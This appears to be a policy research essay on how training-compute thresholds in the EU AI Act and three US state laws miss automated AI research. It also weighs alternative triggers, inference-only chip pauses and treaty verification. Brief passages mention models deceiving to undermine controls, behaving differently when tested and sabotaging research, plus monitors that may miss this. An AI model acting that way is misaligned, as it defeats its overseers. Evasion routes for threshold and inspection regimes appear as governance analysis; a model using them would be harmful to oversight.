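Suppose a laboratory earns $2 billion a year, works in all three states, sells its models in the EU and has a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. In 2028, when the duties in all four laws are in force, it spends 10^27 FLOP running this model as a researcher. If each token takes 4 × 10^11 FLOP, as in the earlier example of a cluster switched to inference, the model processes almost 7 trillion tokens a day. The laboratory then uses the methods its agents found to train a successor from scratch with 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

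The older model's training compute is 20 times the EU threshold and twice the states' threshold, so the full set of duties applies. The laboratory has to notify the Commission and manage systemic risks. In the United States, it needs a safety framework, a transparency report for the release and, in Illinois, a yearly audit.

*The year of research.* Running the model adds nothing to its training compute, however long the laboratory continues. The duties attached to the older model still apply. The state laws require the laboratory's framework to cover the decision to use the model extensively inside the company and the risk that the model gets around human oversight. The laboratory must report an incident if the model deceives the laboratory to undermine its controls, provided that this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. In New York and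 Illinois, a laboratory that operates the model needs a disclosure statement, even if no customer has access to the model.

However, these duties concern harm that the model might cause directly. The state laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. An agent that finds a way to train models with much less compute does none of these things, so the laboratory could file accurate summaries without mentioning the discovery.

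In the EU, the laboratory must keep assessing the older model because it is on the market. If the laboratory had never released the model, it would be less certain that this duty applied. The Act's definition excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. But the Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. A model that only designs training methods might not meet either condition. Pistillo, whom Ansari cites, concludes that the Act covers internally deployed systems with only narrow exceptions.

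The successor was trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is half the EU threshold and a twentieth of the states' threshold. In the three states it is not a frontier model, so the laboratory can release it without a transparency report and leave it out of the quarterly summaries. California and Illinois encourage incident reports for models like this but do not require them. The laboratory is still a large frontier developer, but its size adds duties only for its frontier models, so those duties do not cover the successor.

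If the laboratory then deleted the older model, few state duties would remain. California and New York would still class the laboratory as a frontier developer, because their definitions include anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, but it would have no frontier model left to assess. The engrossed text of the Illinois bill says "trains", so a laboratory that had stopped large training runs could argue that it no longer qualified. A start-up that obtained the recipe and trained only the successor would have no duties under any of the three state laws.

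EU law would cover the successor as a general-purpose model, which gives its provider the lighter duties on documentation and copyright. If the successor is also as capable as the most advanced models, it meets the capability test for systemic risk regardless of its training compute. But providers have to notify the Commission only when a model meets a compute test, unless the Commission has added other criteria. The Commission would therefore have to designate the successor after discovering its abilities itself or receiving a warning from its scientific panel. Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live* reports that this panel has 60 independent experts.

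The count also depends on how the laboratory uses the same 5 × 10^24 FLOP:

| How the laboratory makes the successor | EU count | State count |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, without synthetic data | 5 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^24 |
| From scratch, on the best of 20 trillion private tokens from the older model | 1.3 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^24, if making data does not count |
| By training the older model further | 2.05 × 10^26 | 2.05 × 10^26 |

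In the second case, generating the tokens takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which puts the successor over the EU threshold. If the laboratory published the data, that compute would no longer count, though its competitors could then use the data too. The second case would probably also have fallen under New York's original clause on distillation. A run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP takes about 3.5 million H100-hours at 40% of the chip's top speed. At $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, that costs roughly $5 million to $11 million.

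In the third case, the EU treats the result as a later stage of the same model, so all existing duties continue. This gives developers a reason to start from scratch, and better training methods make that more practical.

The EU applies a different test if another company modifies the older model. That company becomes the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The threshold here is about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, so a modification of 5 × 10^24 FLOP is far below it. But if the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The same modification would then make the company a provider with all the systemic-risk duties.

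### How fast a fixed number loses its meaning

The compute needed for a given capability falls as methods improve, while the legal thresholds stay the same. If methods improve 3x a year, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need 10^25 in about 2.1 years. At 10x a year, this takes one year. At 60x, the estimate for developers catching up to a capability others already have, it takes about seven months.

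The compute used at the frontier is also growing. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari cites a 350-million-fold increase over 13 years, or about 4.5x a year. The table assumes this growth continues from a largest run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the compute used to train the invented laboratory's older model.

| Years from now | Largest run | Compute the capability needs, at 3x a year | At 10x | At 60x |
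|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 9 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 4 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 1.8 × 10^28 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

The last figure in the 60x column is less than GPT-2 took to train in 2019, so it's hard to believe that the compute needed for a frontier ability could keep falling at that rate for three years. But even at the slowest rate, 3x a year, it would take less than eight months before a developer could match the invented laboratory's older model with a run of just under 10^26 FLOP, which would be exempt from all three state laws.

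Matching the predecessor with 5 × 10^24 FLOP requires methods 40 times more efficient. Getting there takes about 3.4 years if efficiency improves 3x a year, 1.6 years at 10x and 11 months at 60x. If the agents improved efficiency only 3x during their year of research, the successor would be about as good as a model trained with the older methods on 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, well short of its predecessor. To match the predecessor within a year, the laboratory would need much faster progress or large gains from distilling the older model.

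As the largest training runs grow, a fixed threshold also covers more models that are far behind the frontier. For example, a company that always trains with 1% of the compute of the largest run uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP today, which is below every threshold for systemic risk or frontier models. In two years it will use 4 × 10^25 FLOP and be subject to the EU's full set of duties, although it will be no closer to the leaders.

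At the same time, someone else could train a model with today's dangerous abilities below the threshold. Suppose training such a model takes 10^26 FLOP now, and better methods cut that tenfold each year. After two years it would take 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold and a fortieth of the other company's run. The Commission might then be processing notifications for dozens of ordinary models without requiring one for the dangerous model.

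The EU's capability test only partly solves this problem. The Commission interprets "high-impact capabilities" as a standard that rises as the most advanced models improve. A model that could help someone build a weapon in 2026 could still do so in 2029, but by then it might no longer be among the most advanced. The Commission could still consider designating the model because of its impact, but only if someone brought it to the Commission's attention.

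Legislators knew that these thresholds would become outdated. The Commission can change the EU threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, but Ansari notes that the Act has no formula for adjusting it automatically. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. When the legislature passed SB 53, it recorded that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk, but it left them for a later law.

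## Whether to keep, lower or replace the thresholds

How much these gaps matter depends on what a threshold is for. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend it as a first filter. A regulator uses training compute to decide which models to examine, then determines from the examination what safeguards each model needs. Such a filter can be useful even if it is wrong about many models, because it leaves most developers alone and a company can estimate training compute before training starts, when there is no model to test.

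In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argues that the link between compute and risk is too unstable to rely on. As Ansari summarises her argument, more compute doesn't consistently mean more risk, and some of a model's ability comes from how people run it.

Because the link between training compute and risk is unstable, a threshold will misclassify some models. Missing a dangerous model is worse than catching a harmless one, which only causes its developer some unnecessary paperwork, because nobody has a reason to examine a model below the threshold. Better training methods lead to more dangerous models being missed, so Hooker's objection gets stronger as automated research improves. Ansari would keep thresholds as a first screen and add other rules for what happens after training.

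### Inference in deployment and inference in training

Toby Ord made a related argument in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025), which he revised for GovAI, an AI governance research group, as *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (October 2025). Both versions distinguish inference in deployment, when a finished model answers requests, from inference during training, when a model's output is used to train the next one.

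Ord illustrates how far inference in deployment can replace training by imagining a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference and performs like one trained with 10^27. His February rule of thumb treats each tenfold increase in inference as worth about five times more training compute. In the October version, he gives a range of 3 to 10 times and notes that the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases. By the February rule, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would need about 70 times its usual inference to perform like one trained at the American states' threshold of 10^26, or between 20 and 530 times using the October range.

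Using much more inference per copy is practical for a few important problems but not for a large AI workforce. Ord points out that if each copy of a model needs 100 times more inference, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies. Models below the threshold are therefore most dangerous where a few very good answers are enough, such as when someone seeks help to build a weapon.

Ord's main example of inference inside training is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind. Its neural network played batches of 25,000 games against itself, using a compute-intensive search through possible moves, and then trained to predict what the search would choose. After 40 days its rating was about 5,185 with the search and 3,055 without it, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. If a similar loop worked for language models, progress could be very fast. Ord worries that the EU's oversight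 begins only when a company puts a model on the market, so a laboratory could keep a much better model to itself. However, the Commission's guidelines also cover some internal use. He wants companies to disclose what their systems can do and how they plan to improve them in the near term.

Research inference fits neither of his categories very well. Agents looking for a better optimiser are not serving customers, and they produce a method rather than training data.

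Ord softened his conclusions between February and October. He wrote in the February abstract that inference scaling in deployment would "derail" governance through training compute, but in the October abstract he wrote that it would "potentially undermine" measures that rely on thresholds. He also changed a heading about "breaking" the strategy to one about complicating it. In the October version, he added that regulators need not abandon thresholds, because heavily trained models also benefit from inference and will probably remain the most capable. He was also more doubtful about the training loop, since no laboratory was known to have made it work for language models. Later measurements of how returns flatten at large budgets fit the October version better.

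### Lower or moving thresholds

In the earlier example, a laboratory ran an older model as a researcher for a year, using 10^27 FLOP, and then trained a successor with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The table shows what each kind of rule would cover. The last column is for a small company that obtains the laboratory's training recipe and makes its own copy of the successor.

| Rule | The year of research | The successor | The small company |
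|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 10^26 | Only through duties on the older model | No | No |
| Lower the threshold to 10^24 | Same | Yes | Yes |
| Trigger on a company's total R&D computing | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trigger on tested capability | If the tests cover research ability | If someone tests it | If someone tests it |
| Duty on large-scale inference | Yes, but not its purpose | Only if it runs at large scale | Probably not |
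| Trigger on research automation | If the company can measure it | Only through the company's duties | No |

Lowering the threshold is the simplest change, and the only one in the table certain to cover the small company. But a run of 10^24 FLOP costs only about $1–2 million at the chip prices used earlier, so the lower threshold would also cover a great many developers whose models pose little danger, and it would still not cover the year of research.

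Whether the threshold should rise or fall at each revision depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to watch the leading companies should rise with the largest training runs, by about 4.5x a year. One meant to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability should fall as methods improve, by a factor of perhaps 3 a year. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, the first would reach 2 × 10^27 after two years and the second 1.1 × 10^25, about 180 times lower, so a single number can't serve both purposes for long.

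How well a falling threshold works also depends on how much the regulator knows about progress in training methods. Suppose the regulator starts at 10^26 FLOP and lowers the threshold 3x a year, following public estimates, while one laboratory's agents secretly make its training 10x more efficient each year. After two years, that laboratory could reproduce an ability that once took 10^26 FLOP with a run of 10^24, about one-eleventh of the revised threshold.

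Ord suggests a two-part test. It would cover any model above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and any model above a lower figure, such as 10^24, if its developers had trained it to benefit from a lot of inference. The test would cover the successor if it was a reasoning model. But developers now train most leading models to reason at length, so the lower figure would in practice become the threshold for nearly everyone. Ord also concedes that the test would be less clear than a single threshold.

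### Triggers based on the company

Ord also thinks secrecy about internal models may strengthen the case for regulating companies instead of models. He cites Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). Unlike the revenue test in the state laws, a true company-based trigger would apply to everything the company did, including its research and smaller models.

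A revenue threshold would miss a company that sold nothing and used its models only for research. Spending on R&D computing is harder to hide. The imagined laboratory's 10^27 FLOP of research inference would cost roughly $1–2 billion even if inference used the chips as efficiently as training does, so a spending threshold in the hundreds of millions of dollars would easily cover it.

A trigger of this kind determines who must report, but not what. If the duties were the same as in the state laws, the laboratory could still keep its discovery to itself, so the rule would need a separate duty to report large gains in training efficiency. The small company would be outside the rule in any case, because the successor costs only about $5–11 million to train. Company triggers therefore work well for the companies where new methods appear but poorly for those that adopt them later.

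### Triggers based on tested capability

A capability trigger applies regardless of how a developer made the model. Pacchiardi and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, propose classifying models under the EU AI Act by their performance in four cognitive domains.

Testing capabilities directly is in principle the best answer to better training methods, since a model would get the same result whether its training took 5 × 10^24 FLOP or a hundred times as much. But a regulator can't examine every small model in depth, so it would need tips, reports from developers or some cheap first screen to choose which models to test. Training compute is the obvious candidate for that screen, so a system meant to replace Heim and Koessler's compute filter would probably still include it.

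A test's result also depends on how many tokens the tester lets the model use. Ord therefore wants regulators to assume large inference budgets, and the EU's code of practice for these models already requires developers to take inference into account. Models can also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Tests also become too easy as models improve, and by February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests.

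Testing the successor for dangerous uses comes after the research that made it possible. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) proposes that safeguards be ready earlier, by the time agents have strong research and engineering abilities of their own. Under such a rule, the regulator would test the older model's research ability before the laboratory's year of research began. However, benchmarks for research ability are weak outside software engineering, and the hard part of research is judging which experiments are worth running.

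### Duties on inference

Ansari's September 2026 taxonomy covers twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, and rates each by whether major commercial providers already use the technology behind it.

| Rating | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ready now | 15 | Counting tokens per request, identifying accounts, limiting request rates, suspending a customer |
| Two to three years | 2 | Classifying work by the parts of a model it activates; secure hardware that confirms which model ran |
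| Five to ten years | 2 | A cryptographic proof or a hardware-backed certificate for each output |
| Speculative | 1 | Measuring the energy used by each request |

"Ready" here means the underlying technology is on the market, not that a regulator could trust the results. The ratings are Ansari's judgements. A second rater checked seven of the twenty, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two.

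The mechanisms look weaker when Ansari considers who might try to evade the rules. Thirteen are adequate against an unsophisticated user, but only three are adequate against a user with a state's resources. Against a state that runs the model on its own hardware, none is adequate and seventeen are inadequate. Most of the mechanisms control customers through a provider's platform, but a laboratory that uses its own model has no outside provider.

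An honest laboratory could still count its research tokens easily, since providers already meter every request for billing. But the meter records how much inference was used, not what it was for. An agent fixing a customer's app and an agent inventing an optimiser may both write a million tokens of code. The classification method in the second row would not distinguish them, because it separates only broad types of work, such as coding from recalling facts. The regulator would have to rely on the laboratory's own labels, such as which team requested the work.

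Ansari also warns that any limit based on the computing pattern of powerful inference will become outdated as methods improve, just as training thresholds do. Ord made a more basic objection in February, that thresholds are meant to regulate dangerous objects, while a count of inference would depend on how people use them. This is a serious problem for a rule about ordinary customers, but less serious for research inside a company, where the regulator wants to know about the use.

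### Measuring automated research

A trigger could instead depend on how much of a company's research is done by AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen measures of automation and its effects, including tests, staff surveys, records of daily work, and figures on staff and spending. Companies would have to collect most of them, but outside groups could estimate researcher numbers and computing use from public sources. Governments could receive the more sensitive figures in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry.

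These measures can mislead even when a company reports them honestly.

| Measure | Who has the information | How an honest report could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute needed for a fixed test score | Research teams, possibly after extra training runs | A larger run can make an old method look more efficient |
| Share of computing used by internal agents | Whoever allocates the chips | Companies may classify the same job differently |
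| Computing as a share of R&D spending | Accountants | A bigger training run raises it without any more automation |
| Speed-up from AI | Individual researchers | People stop counting tasks they no longer think of as theirs |
| Attempts by AI systems to sabotage research | Monitoring teams | A low count may mean that nobody noticed |
| Actions agents may take without approval | Each team's managers | Human approval may be a formality |

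Suppose a laboratory spends $500 million on research staff and $1 billion on computing, so computing is 67% of its spending. If it spends another $1 billion on a larger training run, the share rises to 80%, though its AI agents do no more of the research than before. If instead $300 million of the original $1 billion went on running agents and the price of running them halves, the share falls to 63%, though the agents do the same work. A regulator who saw only the percentage would wrongly conclude that agents were doing more of the research in the first case and less in the second.

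Labelling computing by its use causes similar trouble. An agent may plan experiments, launch a dozen small training runs and then write training examples for the next model. One company might count all of that computing under research agents, while another might divide it among agents, experiments and training data. Both could be reporting honestly, but their figures would not be comparable. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest software that labels each job automatically, which would help if every company used the same categories.

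Of the fourteen measures, training efficiency comes closest to measuring what compute thresholds miss. If the laboratory's agents had made its methods 40 times more efficient, a test at a fixed level of performance should reveal it. But the result may depend on the size of the run, as it did for the Transformer, so a company that reported only small tests could unknowingly understate a discovery.

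Chan, Padarath and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures describe automation that has already happened. They also warn that a company could automate nearly everything and still wait for people to set the direction of research. Automating that last task might barely change the figures but speed up progress dramatically. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) objects that the proposal sets no clear value at which automation becomes excessive. It also mentions a simpler rule that Lifland and colleagues have suggested, a compulsory delay before a company may use a new model for AI research. This rule would not require measuring automation, but it would only postpone the research.

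### The companies' own triggers

Anthropic and OpenAI have set thresholds for automated research in their safety frameworks. As Chan, Padarath and colleagues described them in March 2026, Anthropic's threshold is reached when two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, happens in one. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level when its effect equals giving each OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached the "High" level.

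Both definitions describe what matters better than a number of FLOP does, but they are much harder to measure. If methods improved 3x a year in the reference period, making two years of that progress in one year would be a 9x improvement. Anson Ho's 80% interval for recent progress, from 2x to 50x a year, includes both 3x and 9x, so two careful teams could disagree about whether the same company had met the definition. OpenAI's definition also requires a comparison with how its researchers would have worked without the model, which staff who have used agents every day for two years may no longer know.

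A trigger based on acceleration would also miss progress at the usual speed. If the imagined laboratory's agents made its training methods three times as efficient in a year, that would be no faster than the field's recent pace, by one common estimate. A threshold like Anthropic's would not apply, but the laboratory could match a model trained at any fixed compute threshold using a third of the compute.

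### Reporting and shifting resources

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to pace automated AI research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, responded in August with 23 recommendations. IFP considers the risks serious enough to prepare for but does not argue that automation already justifies slowing down. It notes that full automation might only keep progress going at its present rate.

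IFP wants companies to voluntarily publish how they divide computing among training, research and customers, how often people review agents' work, and how much of their progress comes from better methods, data and scaffolds. Legal duties would cover risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that describe how a model should behave. IFP separately recommends giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models, at least $84 million a year and letting it place staff inside the companies.

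The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in June 2026 that IFP discusses, comes close to a trigger for automated research. It would require reports on an internal model that has shown, "when unprompted", that it can materially speed up or automate AI research. The phrase "when unprompted" could exclude the ordinary case, in which someone tells a laboratory's agents to do research.

IFP also asks CAISI to write guidelines that would set thresholds for unacceptable risk in automated research. If a company crossed one, the government would consider ways to encourage it to move researchers and chips from the riskiest work to safety research, protection against new dangers, or wider use of existing models. Unlike a general slowdown, this would keep the chips in use and let companies keep earning money. But IFP leaves CAISI to work out the thresholds, and it would let companies choose whether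 to report most of the figures needed to apply them. CAISI staff inside the companies might see some of these figures, but only if the companies cooperated.

The reallocation would also need a careful definition of inference. IFP wants chips to move towards inference and new applications, by which it means spreading the benefits of existing models to more people. But the same chips and model can switch between serving customers and doing AI research. Unless the guidelines separated these two uses, a laboratory could comply with the policy by moving chips from training to inference, and end up with more automated researchers than before.

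## Whether a halt on training would hold while inference continues

A halt on training would move chips to inference on a much larger scale than IFP's proposal, because laboratories would have few other uses for them. Most plans for a halt accept this. Companies would lose far less money if they could go on selling access to their existing models than if they had to switch the chips off. But some of those chips would run AI systems that do AI research, and better training methods would reduce the number of chips a country or company needed to cheat. How long a halt held would therefore depend partly on the research done while it was in force.

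### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper that proposed a "hardwired pause". Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Three of the paper's co-authors, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, then described the plan in newspapers. Their article *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, which Mint published in English, claims that a worldwide pause of this kind could last a decade or more, depending on factors such as how quickly training becomes more efficient.

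To run a network, a chip only has to do the forward pass, in which numbers flow from the input to the output. Training also requires a backward pass, which works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and an update to the weights. The chips have to store results from the forward pass to use in the backward pass, and in a large run thousands of chips have to exchange results at every step. Holliday told Nautilus that an inference-only chip would restrict some of the operations needed for training and specialise in those needed for inference. Someone with a great many of these chips still couldn't train a successor to GPT-6 Astra efficiently. Manufacturers could go further and make chips that run only models which have passed safety tests.

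The most extreme design builds one model into the chip. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes the HC1, from the start-up Taalas, whose transistors permanently encode the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model. Taalas claims that the chip produces about 17,000 tokens a second for one user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, though no independent test had been published. The Next Platform (2026) reports that the company had 25 employees at launch and had spent only $30 million on research and development. At the same density, a model with a trillion weights would fill about 125 such chips. Customers have little reason to buy such chips while laboratories replace their models every few months. Eichengreen and his co-authors expect them to become more attractive in a pause, when a model would stay current for years.

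Even these chips leave a little room for training. The HC1 has memory for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust a model's behaviour. Someone has to train an adapter on other hardware, but that takes far less computing than training a model. A laboratory that kept a few chips capable of training might make an adapter that made the model better at research, then load it onto all its HC1s.

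Chips that can run any approved model but can't train one will need more work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a catalogue of 34 building blocks for verification, rates inference-only manufacturing as moderately feasible within one to four years. It says people could probably convert some of today's inference chips, such as Amazon's Inferentia, to training without much effort. Designers would have to deliberately make future chips bad at training, and determined engineers would try to overcome those limits.

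Current inference systems also depend on the chips that the plan would remove. AI Central's *Tools For The Job* describes how the industry has begun to split inference between two kinds of hardware. Specialised chips generate the tokens, while general-purpose processors of the kind used for training handle the prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic at once. A pause would require a new chip for processing prompts too.

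Until factories could make enough of the new chips, laboratories would keep running models on the old ones. Inspectors would have to register nearly all the old chips and check that none was training a frontier model. Fithian thinks the scale of frontier training makes this manageable. By his estimate, training Astra took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, and all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. Chips are also expensive enough to leave sales and tax records. He concedes that the verification tools are still in development.

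As the new chips arrived, states would phase out the old ones. They might keep some in "scientific preserves", facilities under international control where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work.

### What AI researchers could do during such a pause

Holliday points out that inference-only chips would prevent an AI system from training its successor, just as they would prevent a person from doing so. The system could still work on better training methods.

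The phase-out would be the most productive time for that work. Data centres would still be full of chips that can train, and inspectors would be looking for runs on 100,000 of them. One H100 can run a test of 10^19 FLOP in about seven hours, so a laboratory could hide hundreds of tests among ordinary jobs, or run them openly if the agreement allowed small experiments. It would also have far more agents than before, because it could run them on the chips it had used for large training runs. If inference-only chips take up to four years to develop and more years to replace the existing stock, the phase-out could last for most of a decade-long pause.

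After the phase-out, tiny experiments could continue even though large ones would end. A run the size of the NanoGPT speedrun needs at most about 10^18 FLOP. A good gaming graphics card can sustain 10^13 FLOP a second, so it would finish the run in a little over a day. Eichengreen and his co-authors accept that one computer training a small model may be impossible to detect. A hardwired pause would therefore start close to the case of small experiments only and move towards the case of no training at all, but never quite reach it. Agents could still reject bad ideas by testing them at tiny sizes, but they would struggle to confirm methods whose benefits appear mainly in large runs.

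The preserves could matter more than their size suggests. A preserve with 1,000 H100s would perform about 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP a day at 40% of top speed. That is enough to run 3,500 small tests a day, or to repeat in 11 days all the published experiments behind the most compute-intensive innovation in Barnett's catalogue. Transparency would prevent one country from making secret progress there, but it would also let anyone with hidden chips learn every successful method. Governments would have to restrict research by deciding which subjects the preserves could study.

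If larger models could run at the speed Taalas claims, an agent could also think roughly 340 times as fast as one that writes 50 tokens a second. It would still have to wait for experiments, and there would be very few useful ones after the phase-out.

AI systems could also do hardware research. The plan relies on a supply chain in which the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines (which print circuits onto silicon) and the German firm Zeiss alone makes their mirrors. An approved model on an inference-only chip could help engineers elsewhere design replacements. Barnett thinks a new way of making AI chips is unlikely to emerge soon, because chipmaking processes have taken decades to mature. AI might speed up the research that humans did over those decades, but much of the time went on building and testing equipment, which AI would speed up less.

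### Whether a pause could last a decade

Based on Fithian's figures for Astra, training a model with ten times as much compute would take about five months on roughly a million chips. The table shows how many chips it would take to get the same result in the same five months after five and ten years of progress in methods. The first two rates of progress are Forethought's estimates for training runs of a small, fixed size.

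| Progress in training methods | Chips after 5 years | Chips after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15x a year (fixed size, without the Transformer) | 500,000 | 250,000 |
| 1.9x a year (fixed size, with the Transformer) | 40,000 | 1,600 |
| 3x a year | 4,100 | 17 |
| 10x a year | 10 | Less than 1 |

In the first row, the pause could plausibly last a decade. In the second, a cheat would need fewer than 2% of the chips that trained Astra after ten years, and in the third, the pause would become hard to maintain after about five. A real pause would probably push progress towards the slower rates, because nobody could test methods at full size. Large numbers of AI researchers would push it towards the faster ones, and no experiment shows which effect would be stronger. Eichengreen and his co-authors acknowledge that cheating may become easier to hide as training gets more efficient.

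The hardwired version has an important advantage over a simple ban on training. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between two rival countries and finds that it holds only while each has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. If both keep buying chips during the pause, that time shrinks even when both obey the rules. The paper applies its test to Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume in 2040.

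Suppose a country could secretly divert enough of its chips to train a forbidden model in ten months. If its stock of chips grew 3.3x a year, as the world's AI computing capacity has, then after two years the same share of chips could train that model in 28 days. If training methods also improved 3x a year, it would take about three days. Ending the production of training-capable chips would stop the growth in chips but not the improvement in methods, which AI researchers could speed up.

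*AI breakout time* applies a similar idea from nuclear arms control, where breakout time is how long a country would need to build a bomb after abandoning an agreement. The paper cites the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a precedent, describing it as well designed and saying it broke down for largely unrelated political reasons. The comparison fits chips better than models, because a stockpile of uranium can't help design a better centrifuge, but a frontier model may be able to help design a better training run.

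### Why MIRI would restrict research as well

Barnett builds on MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict dangerous AI research as well as the size of training runs.

Controls on chips limit how much compute a cheat can gather, but the amount needed depends on research. Barnett considers algorithmic progress a more serious failure than a breach of a data centre's monitoring. Inspectors can repair the monitoring, but he classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because a government can't make people forget a method.

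Restrictions would also have to cover distributed training, which splits a run among many small clusters. If distributed training worked well enough, a developer could train a forbidden model on clusters each too small for inspectors to monitor. States could respond by limiting the memory in unmonitored clusters, lowering their permitted size, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic such a run would create. Each response would make the regime more intrusive, and a competent adversary might disguise the traffic.

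Verifying limits on human research is already difficult. Researchers can move to countries that refuse to cooperate. A state with no secret programme still has to convince its rivals that it has none, which may mean opening classified laboratories. Barnett is somewhat reassured that others would probably notice if many top researchers disappeared into secret work. That safeguard fails once AI systems do the research, because a secret programme could then need only a few managers, a copy of a model and some chips.

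### Controlling what inference is for

Barnett describes two ways to monitor inference if someone trained a model able to automate AI research. Governments could try to detect forbidden kinds of work, or they could verify that chips run only approved models.

To detect forbidden work, software has to examine what the model is doing. OpenAI already does something similar for its own security. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system that checks the model's internal activity at every generated token and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators, which read the agent's reasoning and actions. This monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the compute needed for the inference it covers. A cluster with enough chips for 580,000 agents could therefore run about 480,000 with this monitoring.

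OpenAI's system looks for data theft, unauthorised access and similar behaviour. Research on training methods would be harder to recognise, because it resembles ordinary programming and an agent could split it into harmless-looking pieces. Monitoring for either would greatly reduce privacy, since inspectors, possibly from a rival country, would need access to prompts and code full of trade secrets and personal data. Automated review could reduce the number of people who read this material, but both countries would have to trust the software.

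Approving models would protect privacy much better than reading their inputs and outputs, because the chip or an inspector would only have to confirm which weights are running. But the owner of an approved model that is good at AI research could use it for that purpose without breaking the rule. To prevent this, regulators would have to refuse approval to any model above some level of research ability. Skill at AI research overlaps heavily with skill at programming, so a limit strict enough to stop the research would also take away some of the models that customers value most.

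The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a simpler rule for a temporary pause within one country. Companies would have to use all their computing for inference for outside customers. This would stop training, small experiments and the companies' own research agents, and regulators could check compliance largely from allocation and billing records. A laboratory might evade the rule by selling inference to a friendly company that did the research for it, so regulators would also need to know who the largest customers were. The AI Futures Project describes the measure as a stopgap until better rules allow training to resume.

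AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes checking compliance with more detailed rules by putting American and Chinese inspectors inside the laboratories. They could walk around the offices and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but could not change anything. The article claims they could reliably verify bans on autonomous AI research and limits on post-training. Inspectors who can read the code could probably tell a research agent from a customer's agent, which chip monitoring can't do. They would also learn the laboratory's best methods, so a country might lose its technical lead to the rival it was trying to restrain.

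None of these measures works on chips that inspectors don't know about. States might stockpile chips before an agreement or refuse to open military data centres. With 1,000 hidden chips, a country would need more than 30 years to repeat Astra's training by today's methods. Under the assumptions of the earlier cluster example, the same chips could run 2,000 to 20,000 research agents at once. A chip census accurate enough to prevent frontier training may therefore still miss far too many chips to prevent automated research.

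Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, states that don't trust the monitoring could switch off their chips and let rival inspectors confirm that they are off. This would show that the declared chips were idle, but it would also end the benefits of inference that make a halt tolerable.

### Objections to restricting research

Research on AI methods has many harmless uses. A method that trains networks with less compute could help a hospital build a tool for reading scans, but it could also let a small cluster train a forbidden model. Barnett leaves the exact scope of his restrictions open, and researchers often can't tell in advance how general a method will be. The Transformer, for example, was first designed for machine translation.

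Restrictions might also protect established companies. Eichengreen and his co-authors warn that a pause could turn the developers of frontier models into privileged monopolists unless regulators prevented it. A ban on finding cheaper training methods would increase that risk, because newcomers rely on such methods to compete.

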